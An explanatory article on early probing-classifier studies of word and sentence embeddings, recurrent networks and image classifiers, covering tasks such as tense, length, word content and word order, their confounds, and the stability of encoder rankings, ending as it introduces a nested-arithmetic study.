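# Early probing classifier studies of sentence embeddings, recurrent networks and image classifiers

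## What a probing classifier is and how the method began

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property of an input from the internal activations of a neural network. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe then predicts the property well on new inputs, researchers infer that the activations carry information about it. Between about 2015 and 2021, the method became one of the main ways to study networks that process language, and parallel work applied it to image classifiers.

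An early study used a probing classifier to test for verb tense. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained a network to translate English into French on about two million sentences, then froze it. They ran English sentences from a corpus of books through its encoder, the part that turns a sentence into a vector, and saved the vectors. An automatic parser labelled each sentence past or present according to its main verb. They trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on 100,000 of these labelled vectors and tested it on 10,000 others. Half the sentences were past and half present, so always guessing the same tense would score 50%. No main-verb form from the training sentences appeared as a main verb in the test sentences, so the classifier could not succeed just by memorising that "walked" is past. It labelled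 86.0% of the test sentences correctly, even though the translation network had not been trained to label tense.

### The parts of a probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gave these experiments a common notation, which fits the studies of images as well as those of language.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the tense experiment |
|---|---|---|
| f | the original network, from input x to output y | the English–French translation network |
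| D_O | the original dataset, on which f trained | about two million sentences with translations |
| f_l(x) | the activations of f at layer l for input x | the sentence vector |
| z | the property of interest | past or present |
| D_P | the probing dataset, made of pairs (x, z) | 120,000 sentences with their tense, including 10,000 for tuning |
| g | the probe, from f_l(x) to a prediction of z | the logistic regression |

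The result is usually the accuracy of g on held-out pairs. Belinkov points out that this accuracy depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on the network. A bigger probe or a different set of probing sentences can change it even when f stays the same.

Training a probe can also be understood as estimating the mutual information I(z; h) between z and the activations h = f_l(x), which is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z. If two tenses are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit before h is known, and activations that always determined the tense would remove all of it. A probe gives only an estimate because it may miss a pattern that a different probe would find.

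### The linear probe

Many of the early probes were linear. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

p(past) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability.

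Suppose a network had only two activations per sentence, and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A past-tense sentence with activations (1.2, 0.3) gets the total 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is about 0.83, so the probe correctly predicts "past". A present-tense sentence at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.2, which gives a probability of "past" of about 0.23, so the probe correctly predicts "present". Another present-tense sentence, at (0.6, 0.2), gets 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62, so the probe wrongly predicts "past". Its accuracy on these three sentences is two out of three. The line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5 separates the activations the probe labels "past" from those it labels "present", and the weight vector (2, −1) points at right angles to that line, towards the "past" side.

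Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). The three sentences contribute about 0.18, 0.26 and 0.97, so the misclassified one affects the weights most. For a property with more than two values, the probe has one row of weights per value and computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns the row totals into probabilities that sum to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used this form on image classifiers. They noted that its training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

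A linear probe can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose the activations for present-tense sentences lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those for past-tense sentences lie at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The activations determine the tense completely, but no straight line separates the two groups. A probe with a hidden layer (a multi-layer perceptron) can separate them. Researchers continue to disagree about how much they can conclude when such a probe succeeds.

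### The networks that researchers probed

The simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector is to average the vectors of its words. Methods such as word2vec give each word a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, often a few hundred. Words that appear near similar words in text get similar vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same sentence vector, because averaging ignores word order.

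A recurrent network takes the words one by one and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at every word. In the simple recurrent network the update is

h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the vector of the current word, h(t−1) the previous hidden state, and W, U and b are learned. The function tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Since every step overwrites the whole state, information from early words tends to fade. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, eases this with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes anew at each word. Its update is

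h(t) = u(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − u(t)) ⊙ c(t),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, u(t) is the update gate and c(t) is a candidate for the new state. Where an entry of u(t) is close to 1, the old value survives almost untouched. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU. It has a separate memory vector beside the hidden state, and three gates that regulate what enters the memory, what stays there and what passes out to the hidden state. The translation encoder in the tense experiment was a pair of LSTMs running over the sentence in opposite directions.

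BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes in all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) at once instead of passing a hidden state from word to word. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. The smaller standard version has 12 layers and the larger one has 24, so a researcher can choose which token and layer to probe. BERT also adds a token named CLS, which doesn't represent any word, to the front of every input. Its vector commonly serves as a summary of the whole text for classification.

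Convolutional image classifiers slide small learned filters across a picture. Each layer produces one grid per filter, which records how strongly that filter responds at each position. Deeper layers usually have coarser grids and more filters. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, goes from 56 by 56 positions with 256 filters at an early stage to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 filters near the end. The last layer is a linear classifier over the image categories.

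### Word vectors in 2015

Belinkov traces the method to two papers from the same conference, held in Lisbon in September 2015. Both dealt with vectors of single words.

In earlier work, word vectors had improved parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, by up to four percentage points when the parser had no part-of-speech tags. The vectors evidently held some grammatical information, but nobody had checked what it was. To find out, Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single words, without their spelling or context, in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish. The classifiers had to predict the word's part of speech, the part of speech of the word it depends on, the type of grammatical link between the two and, where the language and the data allowed, gender, case, number and tense.

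Köhn compared the scores with the accuracy of always choosing the most common class and with an approximate ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its most common class in the training data. The ceiling is below 100% because a word like "put" has the same vector in the past and present tense. The better word vectors came near this ceiling on every task. With 200 dimensions, four of the five methods averaged between 80% and 83% across tasks, while GloVe, a popular method, averaged about 70%. Vectors built from grammatical links instead of neighbouring words did best. They lost 8 points when Köhn cut them to ten dimensions, compared with 23 for word2vec's standard skip-gram method. A parser had already marked the grammatical links in the text used to build these vectors, which makes their advantage less surprising.

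Köhn also concluded that when a linear classifier has high accuracy, the words of a class lie "in a single convex region of the vector space". A linear classifier scores each class with a linear function and picks the class with the highest score. Scores along a straight line between two points are weighted averages of the scores at its ends, so a class that has the highest score at both points also has it everywhere between them. Each class therefore occupies one convex region, with no holes or separate parts. This conclusion does not depend on any later use of the vectors. One weakness is that the same word could appear in both the training and the test text, so a classifier could gain some accuracy by memorizing individual words.

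*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, presented in Lisbon by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), predicted facts about countries and cities from their word vectors. These were 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news. The labels came from FreeBase, a public database of facts, and covered 954 attributes for 260 countries and 317 for 1,645 cities. Some attributes were yes-or-no, such as membership of the World Bank, and others were numeric, such as latitude or fertility rate. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each attribute. They divided the data by place, so every country in the test set was new to the classifier.

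For yes-or-no attributes of countries, accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for always giving the more common answer and 0.96 for a model given the FreeBase facts themselves as input. For numeric attributes, the error was the distance between a country's predicted rank and its correct rank, as a share of the full list. The typical error was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for predicting the mean and 0.14 for the model given the facts. The gains over guessing were moderate and varied widely between attributes. Latitude and longitude had the lowest error, at 0.07. Predictions of numeric ISO country codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order, were worse than guessing the mean.

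The classifier predicted telephone calling codes well, although they look just as arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues explain that codes beginning with 2 belong mostly to Africa and those beginning with 3 or 4 to parts of Europe, so a classifier can predict the code from a vector that reflects geography. The vectors probably held location rather than the codes themselves, which makes this an early and clear example of a difficulty that probing has faced ever since.

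### Several fields take up the idea in 2016

Within a year several groups were training classifiers on the internal representations of larger networks. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight studied a neural translation system. Older systems had grammar built in explicitly and neural ones did not, so they wanted to find out what kind of syntax the network had learned, and how much. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, and Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied sentence vectors. Three researchers in Amsterdam presented a workshop paper on recurrent networks doing arithmetic, which Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) later extended in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive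 Neural Networks Process*. Alain and Bengio, who worked on vision models, likened their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The terminology had not yet settled, and "auxiliary prediction task", "diagnostic classifier" and "probe" all referred to much the same procedure.

These groups were all dissatisfied with the usual way of judging a representation, which was to use it in a practical task and look at the score. Adi and colleagues objected that such comparisons are coarse and reveal little about which information a sentence vector holds. A vector that helps with sentiment classification might do so because it captures word choice, word order or sentence length, and the score does not show which. The score can even be misleading, as in a benchmark cited by Conneau and colleagues on whether one sentence follows from another. Checking for negation words was enough to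 get good results there, so a system could do well even if it captured very little of the meaning. A question about tense or sentence length is much narrower, and researchers can balance the data so that the easy shortcuts stop working.

Probing also had advantages over the other main technique of the time, plotting the activity of individual units and looking for patterns. Hupkes and colleagues tried this on their own network and found suggestive units, but could draw no firm conclusions. Inspection by eye covers only a few examples at a time and can easily miss information spread over many units. A probe uses all the units together and gives a single score over thousands of inputs. Because it needs only vectors, researchers can also use it to compare networks of quite different design.

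### What the early authors inferred

Researchers concluded from a successful probe that the representation contained the information. Conneau and colleagues wrote that if the tense classifier works, the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". Hupkes and colleagues went further, writing that high accuracy indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network". The first claim could be true without the second if a network passed along a trace of tense already present in its word vectors without computing anything about tense. Belinkov observes that this literature often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them exactly.

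Researchers also treated a probe's failure as evidence that a property was absent. Adi and colleagues' basic premise was that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, "then this property is not encoded in the representation". They added in brackets, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". This qualification matters because, as the four-point example above shows, a linear probe can fail to predict a property that is fully present. Hupkes and colleagues wrote more cautiously that low accuracy "suggests" that the property is absent.

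The third inference concerned the form of the probe. In the arithmetic network of Hupkes and colleagues, a linear layer produced the answer from the hidden state, so they thought it reasonable to assume that whatever the network had computed would also be available to a linear classifier. On this view, the network could also extract anything that a linear probe can. Gate values pass through a multiplication and a further non-linear function before they have any effect, so Hupkes and colleagues expected to need a more complex probe for them. They warned that this "bears the risk that the classifier infers features that are not actually used". Alain and Bengio had a similar reason for using linear probes, since the final layer of an image classifier is a linear classifier.

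Conneau and colleagues went beyond linear probes. They made their training sets large enough to train multi-layer probes, in case the vectors encoded a property non-linearly. On tense, the multi-layer probe reached 88.1%, two points above logistic regression. Neither result shows whether the translation network uses tense when it produces French. In Belinkov's judgement, early work largely took such use for granted.

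## Testing what a single sentence vector records

An encoder that gives every sentence a vector of the same size may lose information about long sentences, because it has no more numbers for fifty words than for five. Adi and colleagues tested whether such vectors record three properties of any sequence: its length, the items in it and their order. They compared averages of word2vec vectors with vectors from an LSTM autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a sentence into a vector and a decoder network tries to reproduce the sentence from that vector alone. They trained both models on a million Wikipedia sentences at five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 dimensions, then discarded the decoder and probed the vectors.

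### Length, word content and word order

The probe was a multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer. Adi and colleagues trained it on vectors from 150,000 sentences and tested it on 25,000 others. In the length task, it classified each sentence into one of eight length ranges, from 5–8 words to 34–70. In the word-content task, it received the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and predicted whether that word occurred in the sentence. In the word-order task, it received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which came first. Each pair appeared in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

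For the word-content task, Adi and colleagues chose each negative example, a word that does not occur in the sentence, from the words that served as positive examples for other sentences. They found that when negative words were drawn at random from the whole corpus, probes tended to memorise which words were usually positive and which were usually negative, which a probe can do without using the sentence vector. If "river" is a positive example for one sentence and a negative example for another, the probe has to compare the word with the sentence vector.

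Classifiers predicted sentence length from the autoencoder's vectors with 82% to 87% accuracy when the vectors had enough dimensions, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the largest class. Accuracy on word order reached 91% with 1,000 dimensions. Averaged vectors of 100 or 300 dimensions did much better than the autoencoder's vectors on word content. The autoencoder's accuracy on this task peaked at 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, although the decoder was still getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder can supply likely words by itself, so the encoder can put less information in the vector. If so, the quality of the reproduced sentences is a poor measure of what the vector contains.

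The averaged vectors also scored 45% to 65% on length and 70% on word order. Both scores needed an explanation, because an average keeps neither the number of words nor their order.

### Why an average reveals length

Suppose the n word vectors of a sentence are independent and have k entries each, and every entry has mean zero and variance s². The sum of n such entries has variance n·s². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so each entry of the average vector a has variance s²/n. The squared norm ‖a‖² (the squared length of the vector as an arrow) is the sum of its k squared entries, and the expected square of a zero-mean entry is its variance. Therefore

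E‖a‖² = k·s²/n.

The norm of an average of n word vectors shrinks roughly as 1/√n, because positive and negative entries cancel more completely as n grows. An average of 20 word vectors has about half the norm of an average of 5, since √(5/20) = 1/2.

The effect is much stronger for short sentences. Going from 5 words to 8 lowers the norm by about 21%, while going from 30 to 33 lowers it by about 5%. If the entries are independent and normally distributed, the norm of a 300-dimensional average varies by about 4% between sentences of the same length, so small differences in length are easy to detect in short sentences but barely detectable in long ones. Real word vectors also have a mean μ that isn't exactly zero, so the expected squared norm is ‖μ‖² + k·s²/n, which levels off as n grows. Adi and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the norms of their 300-dimensional averages.

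They also checked whether accuracy on the length test depended on particular words, since some words may be more common in long sentences. When they replaced every word with a random dictionary word and reran the test, accuracy fell only slightly, so the number of words mattered much more than which words they were.

It is less certain whether the norm is the main source of this information. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) tested this in *Probing with Noise*. They trained a multi-layer probe to predict sentence length from averaged GloVe word vectors, then repeated the training twice, once with only the norms randomized and once with only the directions randomized. Guessing scores 0.5 on their measure, and perfect prediction scores 1.

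| Vectors given to the probe | Score on sentence length |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.948 |
| Original direction, random norm | 0.938 |
| Random direction, original norm | 0.548 |
| Both random | 0.500 |

The norm alone carried some information about length, but the probe could do almost as well without it. This may be because the averaging argument applies to direction too. If word vectors share a non-zero mean, the average of a long sentence lies close to that mean, while the average of a short one points in a more random direction. Adi and colleagues' explanation is therefore mathematically sound but probably doesn't fully account for what a probe uses. They worked with different word vectors and never removed the norm. Klubička and Kelleher found that the norm of averaged BERT vectors carried almost no information about length, but a little about whether a word was out of place.

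### How much word order comes from English

A probe can often guess the order of two words without any information about the sentence, because some English words usually come before others, as "the" usually comes before a noun. Adi and colleagues tested whether this explained the 70% that averaged vectors scored on word order. They left out the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two word vectors. Accuracy fell by about three points for the averaged vectors, but dropped significantly for the autoencoder. The probe on averaged vectors had therefore relied mostly on typical English word order, while the autoencoder's vectors contained the order of words in the particular sentence.

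In a second control, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of every sentence and encoded the shuffled sentences with the same networks. Word-order accuracy on averaged vectors fell to chance, as expected. The autoencoder's accuracy stayed close to its earlier level on all three tasks, although it had been trained only on normal sentences. Its decoder did much worse on shuffled text. At 1,000 dimensions, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct sentence, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. They concluded that the encoder was a general encoder of sequences, and that most of what the system had learned about English was in the decoder they had discarded.

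Skip-thought vectors come from an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. Shuffling lowered their accuracy from 82.1% to 68.2% for length, from 79.7% to 76.4% for word content and from 81.1% to 76.5% for word order. This encoder evidently depended more on normal English word order than the autoencoder did, but the comparison is loose because the skip-thought encoder had also trained on different text and had 4,800 dimensions.

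### Testing for who did what to whom

Length, content and order are surface properties, and a vector could preserve all three without making the meaning of the sentence easy to recover. In the same year, Ettinger and colleagues proposed probes for semantic composition, the way the meaning of a sentence follows from its words and structure. In one task, a classifier must decide whether the professor did the recommending. "The professor recommended the student" is a positive example and "the student recommended the professor" a negative one, so the classifier cannot rely on which words appear. Passive sentences and relative clauses also make nearby words an unreliable cue. "The school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" is positive, although "professor" and "recommended" appear at the end, in a clause about the researcher.

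Their other proposal was a test of negation. A probe that only detects "not" would reveal little about meaning, so they varied what the negation applies to in sentences that each contain one negation and nearly the same words. "The professor who did not like the school recommended the researcher" means that a recommendation took place, while "The professor who liked the school did not recommend the researcher" means that it did not.

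Ettinger and colleagues ran a small pilot with 1,000 training and 500 test sentences, all active or passive. They trained a logistic regression to classify "school" as the agent, which performs the action, or the patient, which undergoes it. It scored 47.98% on averaged GloVe vectors, 48.57% on vectors from another averaging method and 91.15% on skip-thought vectors. All three kinds of vector gave 100% when the task was only to detect whether "school" occurred. They pointed out that in sentences this simple, a rule based on word order might be enough to find the agent.

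In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) built a program that generates sentences with varied structure and records who does what in each. They kept some noun–verb combinations out of the training set so that a probe could not memorise them. Probes trained to detect whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb reached only 62% to 63% accuracy on skip-thought vectors, and 50.1% on vectors from InferSent, an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The generated sentences also had a balanced vocabulary, which lowered accuracy on word order for averaged word vectors to 55.0%, from the 70% that Adi and colleagues had found on natural text.

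Accuracy was much higher on negation, where the probe had to determine whether a given verb was negated, often with adverbs between the negation and the verb. Three of the four encoders that read words in order scored 96.6% to 99.0%. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the encoders linked each negation to the next verb, a rule that works for these sentences but would fail on harder ones. The fourth encoder, a version of skip-thought that combines a forward and a backward reading of the sentence, scored 74.7%. On the backward pass, the network reads the verb before the negation, so it cannot use that rule. Each of its two passes also had only half as many dimensions, which may have lowered its score.

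### Ten tasks for one vector

Conneau and colleagues assembled a broad set of ten probing tasks, some adapted from Adi and colleagues and from Shi, Padhi and Knight, and released the data publicly. In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) ran the same tasks on eleven other sentence encoders. Most of the examples in the table come from their paper.

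| Task | What the probe predicts | Example and label |
|---|---|---|
| Length | one of 6 length ranges | "I can't wait to show you and Mr. Taylor." → 9–12 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words occurs | "She eyed him skeptically." → "eyed" |
| Word swap | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | "This is my Eve Christmas." → swapped |
| Tree depth | depth of the grammatical tree, from 5 to 12 | "The leaves were in various of stages of life." → 10 |
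| Top constituents | sequence of the largest phrases, in 20 classes | "Did he buy anything from Troy?" → verb, noun phrase, verb phrase, punctuation |
| Tense | tense of the main verb | "She eyed him skeptically." → past |
| Subject number | singular or plural subject | "… this vacation would have to be it." → singular |
| Object number | singular or plural direct object | "He received the 200 points." → plural |
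| Odd word | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | "… if it was real or a spoonful" (originally "ploy") → changed |
| Clause order | whether two joined clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories." → inverted |

All ten tasks are set up like the tense experiment, with balanced classes and 100,000 training sentences of 5 to 28 words. The probe receives only the sentence vector. In Adi and colleagues' word-content and word-order tasks, the probes also needed word vectors, so their scores depended partly on those vectors.

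The other rules block particular shortcuts. The number tasks, like the tense task, use different target words in training and test. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to separate depth from length. A classifier given only the length scored 18.1% on tree depth, barely above the 17.9% from always choosing the most common class. In the odd-word task, the new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so a classifier can't detect it by looking for rare pairs.

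They tested three encoder designs. Two were pairs of LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions and produce one hidden state per word. BiLSTM-last, the design in the tense experiment described earlier, uses the last hidden state as the sentence vector. BiLSTM-max sets each entry of the sentence vector to the largest value of that entry across all the hidden states, which is called max-pooling. The third was a convolutional network, also with max-pooling. All three took the same pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors as input.

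Conneau and colleagues trained each design in seven ways: translating English into French, into German and into Finnish; reproducing the input; writing out its grammatical tree; predicting the next sentence; and natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also tested each design untrained, with random weights. The next table gives accuracies in per cent. Its three encoders, trained or untrained, all use the BiLSTM-max design.

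| Task | Most common class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Trained on French translation | Trained on parser's trees | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 100 |
| Word swap | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 84.0 |
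| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| Odd word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 85.0 |

Translation training clearly improved results on grammatical structure and number, and the target language made little difference. It also made individual words much harder to identify from the vector, with word-content accuracy falling from 88.8% without training to 58.3%. Accuracy was only 17.5% after training to reproduce the input, even though that task requires the decoder to recover every word. The information must still have been in the vector, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stored it in a form their probe could not easily read.

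The encoder's design affected probing results even when performance on the training task was nearly the same. The three designs had BLEU scores between 25.9 and 27.3 on translation into French, but probing classifiers trained on their vectors scored between 41.3% and 58.3% on word content and between 52.0% and 73.2% on the odd-word task.

### Redundant sentences

Averaged word vectors scored 89.1% on tense, almost as much as the trained encoders, although an average does not mark which verb is the main one. Word vectors reflect tense and number, so their average reflects the majority value in the sentence. That value is often the correct label, because most verbs in an English sentence tend to share a tense and nouns often share a number. Conneau and colleagues found that the majority value matched the correct label 95.2% of the time for tense, 75.9% for subject number and 78.7% for object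 number.

Using different target words in the training and test sets does not remove this shortcut. A probe trained without "walked" as a main verb can still infer the tense from another past-tense verb in the same sentence. A simple classifier based only on which words occur scored 77.7% on tense, and the words it associated most strongly with the past were verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced".

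A rule that always chose the most common tense in the sentence would score 95.2%, more than any encoder in the study, so the tense task gives very little evidence that an encoder has identified the main verb. The number tasks are more informative. The translation encoder scores 90.3% on subject number, well above the 75.9% from the same kind of rule, so its vector must hold more than the most common number in the sentence. But averaged vectors also beat the rule, with 82.1%, so knowing which noun is the subject can't explain all of the translation encoder's lead over it.

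### Scores above the human bound

The encoder trained to write out grammatical trees scored 95.1% on both subject and object number, above the human bounds of 88.0% and 86.5%. For tasks that depend on a parser, the bound is the share of labels a linguist found correct in 200 test sentences. A probe that always gave the true answer would agree with the labels only that often, so a probe that scores higher must repeat some of the parser's mistakes.

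This encoder had a good opportunity to learn them, because the same parser labelled the probing data and produced the encoder's training trees. Conneau and colleagues concluded that its high scores were probably an artefact. Its advantage over the translation encoder disappeared on the odd-word and clause-order tasks, whose labels do not come from the parser.

Training on the parser's trees cannot be the whole explanation, though. The translation encoder also exceeded the bound on tense and on both number tasks, and even averaged vectors exceeded it on tense, by 4.1 points. The probe learns from 100,000 labels made by the parser, so it can learn the parser's regular errors however the encoder was trained. The bound is also rough, since with 200 sentences and a true rate near 85%, its standard error is about 2.5 points. A score 4 points above it could be due to chance, but the parser-trained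 encoder's margins of 7.1 and 8.6 points on number are harder to explain that way.

### The untrained encoder and the odd word

The untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3% on the odd-word task, about the same as the 73.2% it scored after training on French translation. Detecting that "spoonful" does not belong in a sentence seems to require some knowledge of meaning, and averaged word vectors scored only 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues inferred that the design "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". Random recurrent weights record some information about word positions, but this alone should not help, because the replaced word could be anywhere in the sentence.

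Conneau and colleagues then compared the probe on the untrained encoder with people judging the same sentences. About 48% of the sentences were unaltered. People accepted 62% as unaltered, and their mistakes made sense because some replacements produce a good sentence. The probe called 83% of the sentences altered, for no reason the researchers could see. It correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", in which "reunite" had replaced "undermine", although people found the sentence acceptable.

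Other groups got lower scores. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran the same task on their own untrained pair of LSTMs and got 49.7%, which is chance. The trained InferSent they tested, also a BiLSTM-max, scored 53.0%. None of the eleven encoders that Perone and colleagues tested exceeded 59.2%. In the original study, every encoder that scored above 60% used max-pooling, while the BiLSTM-last encoders scored between 49.6% and 55.6%.

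Max-pooling could also introduce a technical error. Software usually processes sentences in batches and pads them to the same length with filler symbols. If the maximum includes these symbols' positions, a sentence's vector can depend on its padding. Wieting and Kiela found that the original version of InferSent had pooled over padding symbols, and warned that padding, pooling and sorting can favour some methods on some tasks without anyone noticing. Neither study establishes that this caused the 73%, but the result looks more like a product of one experimental setup than a property of LSTMs.

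The data may also contain a cue of their own. The classifier based only on word occurrence scored 38.0% on the odd-word task, far below the 50% expected by chance with two balanced classes. This suggests that the link between particular words and the "changed" label in the training set was reversed in the test set. Translation training did not raise the 73% score, whatever produced it. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, a reader would naturally have credited that training with teaching the encoder which words belong together.

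Wieting and Kiela's comparison also helps show which tasks benefit from training. On tense, their untrained LSTMs scored 86.6% and the trained InferSent 86.8%. The gaps were larger on word swap, where skip-thought vectors scored 69.4% and the untrained LSTMs 55.2%, and on clause order, where skip-thought vectors scored 68.9% and the untrained LSTMs 63.1%. Those two tasks depend on word order, which pretrained word vectors do not supply.

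### Probing scores and practical tasks

If probing tasks measure something useful, encoders that do well on them might also do well on practical tasks. Conneau and colleagues tested this with more than 40 combinations of encoder and training. They ranked the combinations on each probing task and on practical tasks such as sentiment, entailment, question type and sentence similarity, then computed Spearman correlations between the rankings. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

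Word content correlated positively with every practical task. Conneau and colleagues took this as a sign that recognising words was enough for much of the practical work, and that the tasks did not require much abstract knowledge. Sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. The odd-word and clause-order tasks had the most positive correlations after word content. Training on natural language inference gave the best practical results, even though training on translation did better on most probing tasks, so vectors that let a classifier recover more grammar were not reliably more useful.

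These correlations did not hold up well on other sets of encoders. Perone and colleagues found that averaged vectors from ELMo, a language model whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, had the highest score on length and the best results on five of nine practical classification tasks. A method that joins several kinds of average led on word content, with 98.9%, but did not lead on the practical tasks. *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) used Perone and colleagues' results to calculate an average correlation of 0.64 between probing and practical tasks. Of the ten probing tasks in *Vec2Sent* (2020), word content was the weakest predictor, with correlations that averaged 0.23 and fell as low as −0.09.

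The choice of encoders probably explains much of this disagreement. Conneau and colleagues compared many variants of a few designs, all trained on the same word vectors, while the later studies compared published systems that differed in almost every respect. A correlation across one collection of encoders is weak evidence of whether a particular encoder would improve if word content were easier to read from its vectors.

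### Whether rankings survive a different probe

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested an assumption behind all these comparisons, that the ranking of encoders does not depend much on the probe. They used seven encoders and nine probing tasks, six of them from the set of ten, and repeated every experiment with four kinds of classifier and six training sizes between 2,000 and 100,000 sentences. The vectors contained the same information each time, so any change in the ranking had to come from the probing setup.

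For a fixed classifier, changing the amount of data altered the rankings moderately. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings at two data sizes was about 0.8 for logistic regression, multi-layer perceptrons and random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), but 0.63 for naive Bayes, which treats the entries of the vector as independent evidence. The lowest correlation was about 0.5 for the first three classifiers and 0.17 for naive Bayes.

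Changing the classifier mattered more. Logistic regression and multi-layer perceptrons agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79 (now computed on scores instead of ranks), but logistic regression and naive Bayes averaged only 0.20. These averages somewhat understate the agreement because Eger and colleagues counted statistically weak correlations as zero, which with seven encoders meant anything below about 0.55.

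Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences agreed best with the other settings overall. A size of 100,000 sentences, which Conneau and colleagues had chosen to suit multi-layer probes, was among the least stable, along with 2,000. In their results for the French translation encoder, a multi-layer probe beat logistic regression by 6.0 points on tree depth and 3.6 on clause order, but by only 1.4 on top constituents. Eger and colleagues stress that a stable setting is not necessarily correct. Several probes can agree because they all miss the same information.

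They then applied the stable setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Encoders' scores in these languages mostly had zero or weakly positive correlations with their English scores, and agreed more closely across the three languages. Only the word-swap scores correlated positively with English in all three. The non-English datasets were small, in one case just 1,642 sentences, and their word-content task covered 30 words instead of 1,000, so the data, rather than the languages, may explain part of the difference.

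## How a recurrent network computes nested arithmetic

A recurrent network builds its sentence vector word by word, but the probes described so far examined only the finished vector. Hupkes and colleagues studied the intermediate steps. They were interested in hierarchical structure, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, because a network that reads left to right often processes part of a phrase long before it can combine that part with the rest.

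The researchers used bracketed sums instead of English. English mixes nesting with ambiguous words, irregular forms and idioms. It is also hard to write down the exact meaning of an English phrase, let alone what a network should hold in memory halfway through it. In (10 − (5 + 3)), the meaning of every phrase is a number, and the brackets show the structure. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, adds that results on English are hard to interpret whether a network succeeds or fails. A network may succeed through a shortcut that ignores structure, and a failure may be specific to that one trained network.

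### The language and the networks

The arithmetic language has 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so an expression with nine numerals has eight operators and sixteen brackets, 33 words in all. Because the language includes subtraction, the placement of the brackets can change the result. For example, ((8 − 5) − 2) is 1, while (8 − (5 − 2)) is 5. If the language had only addition, a network could ignore the brackets.

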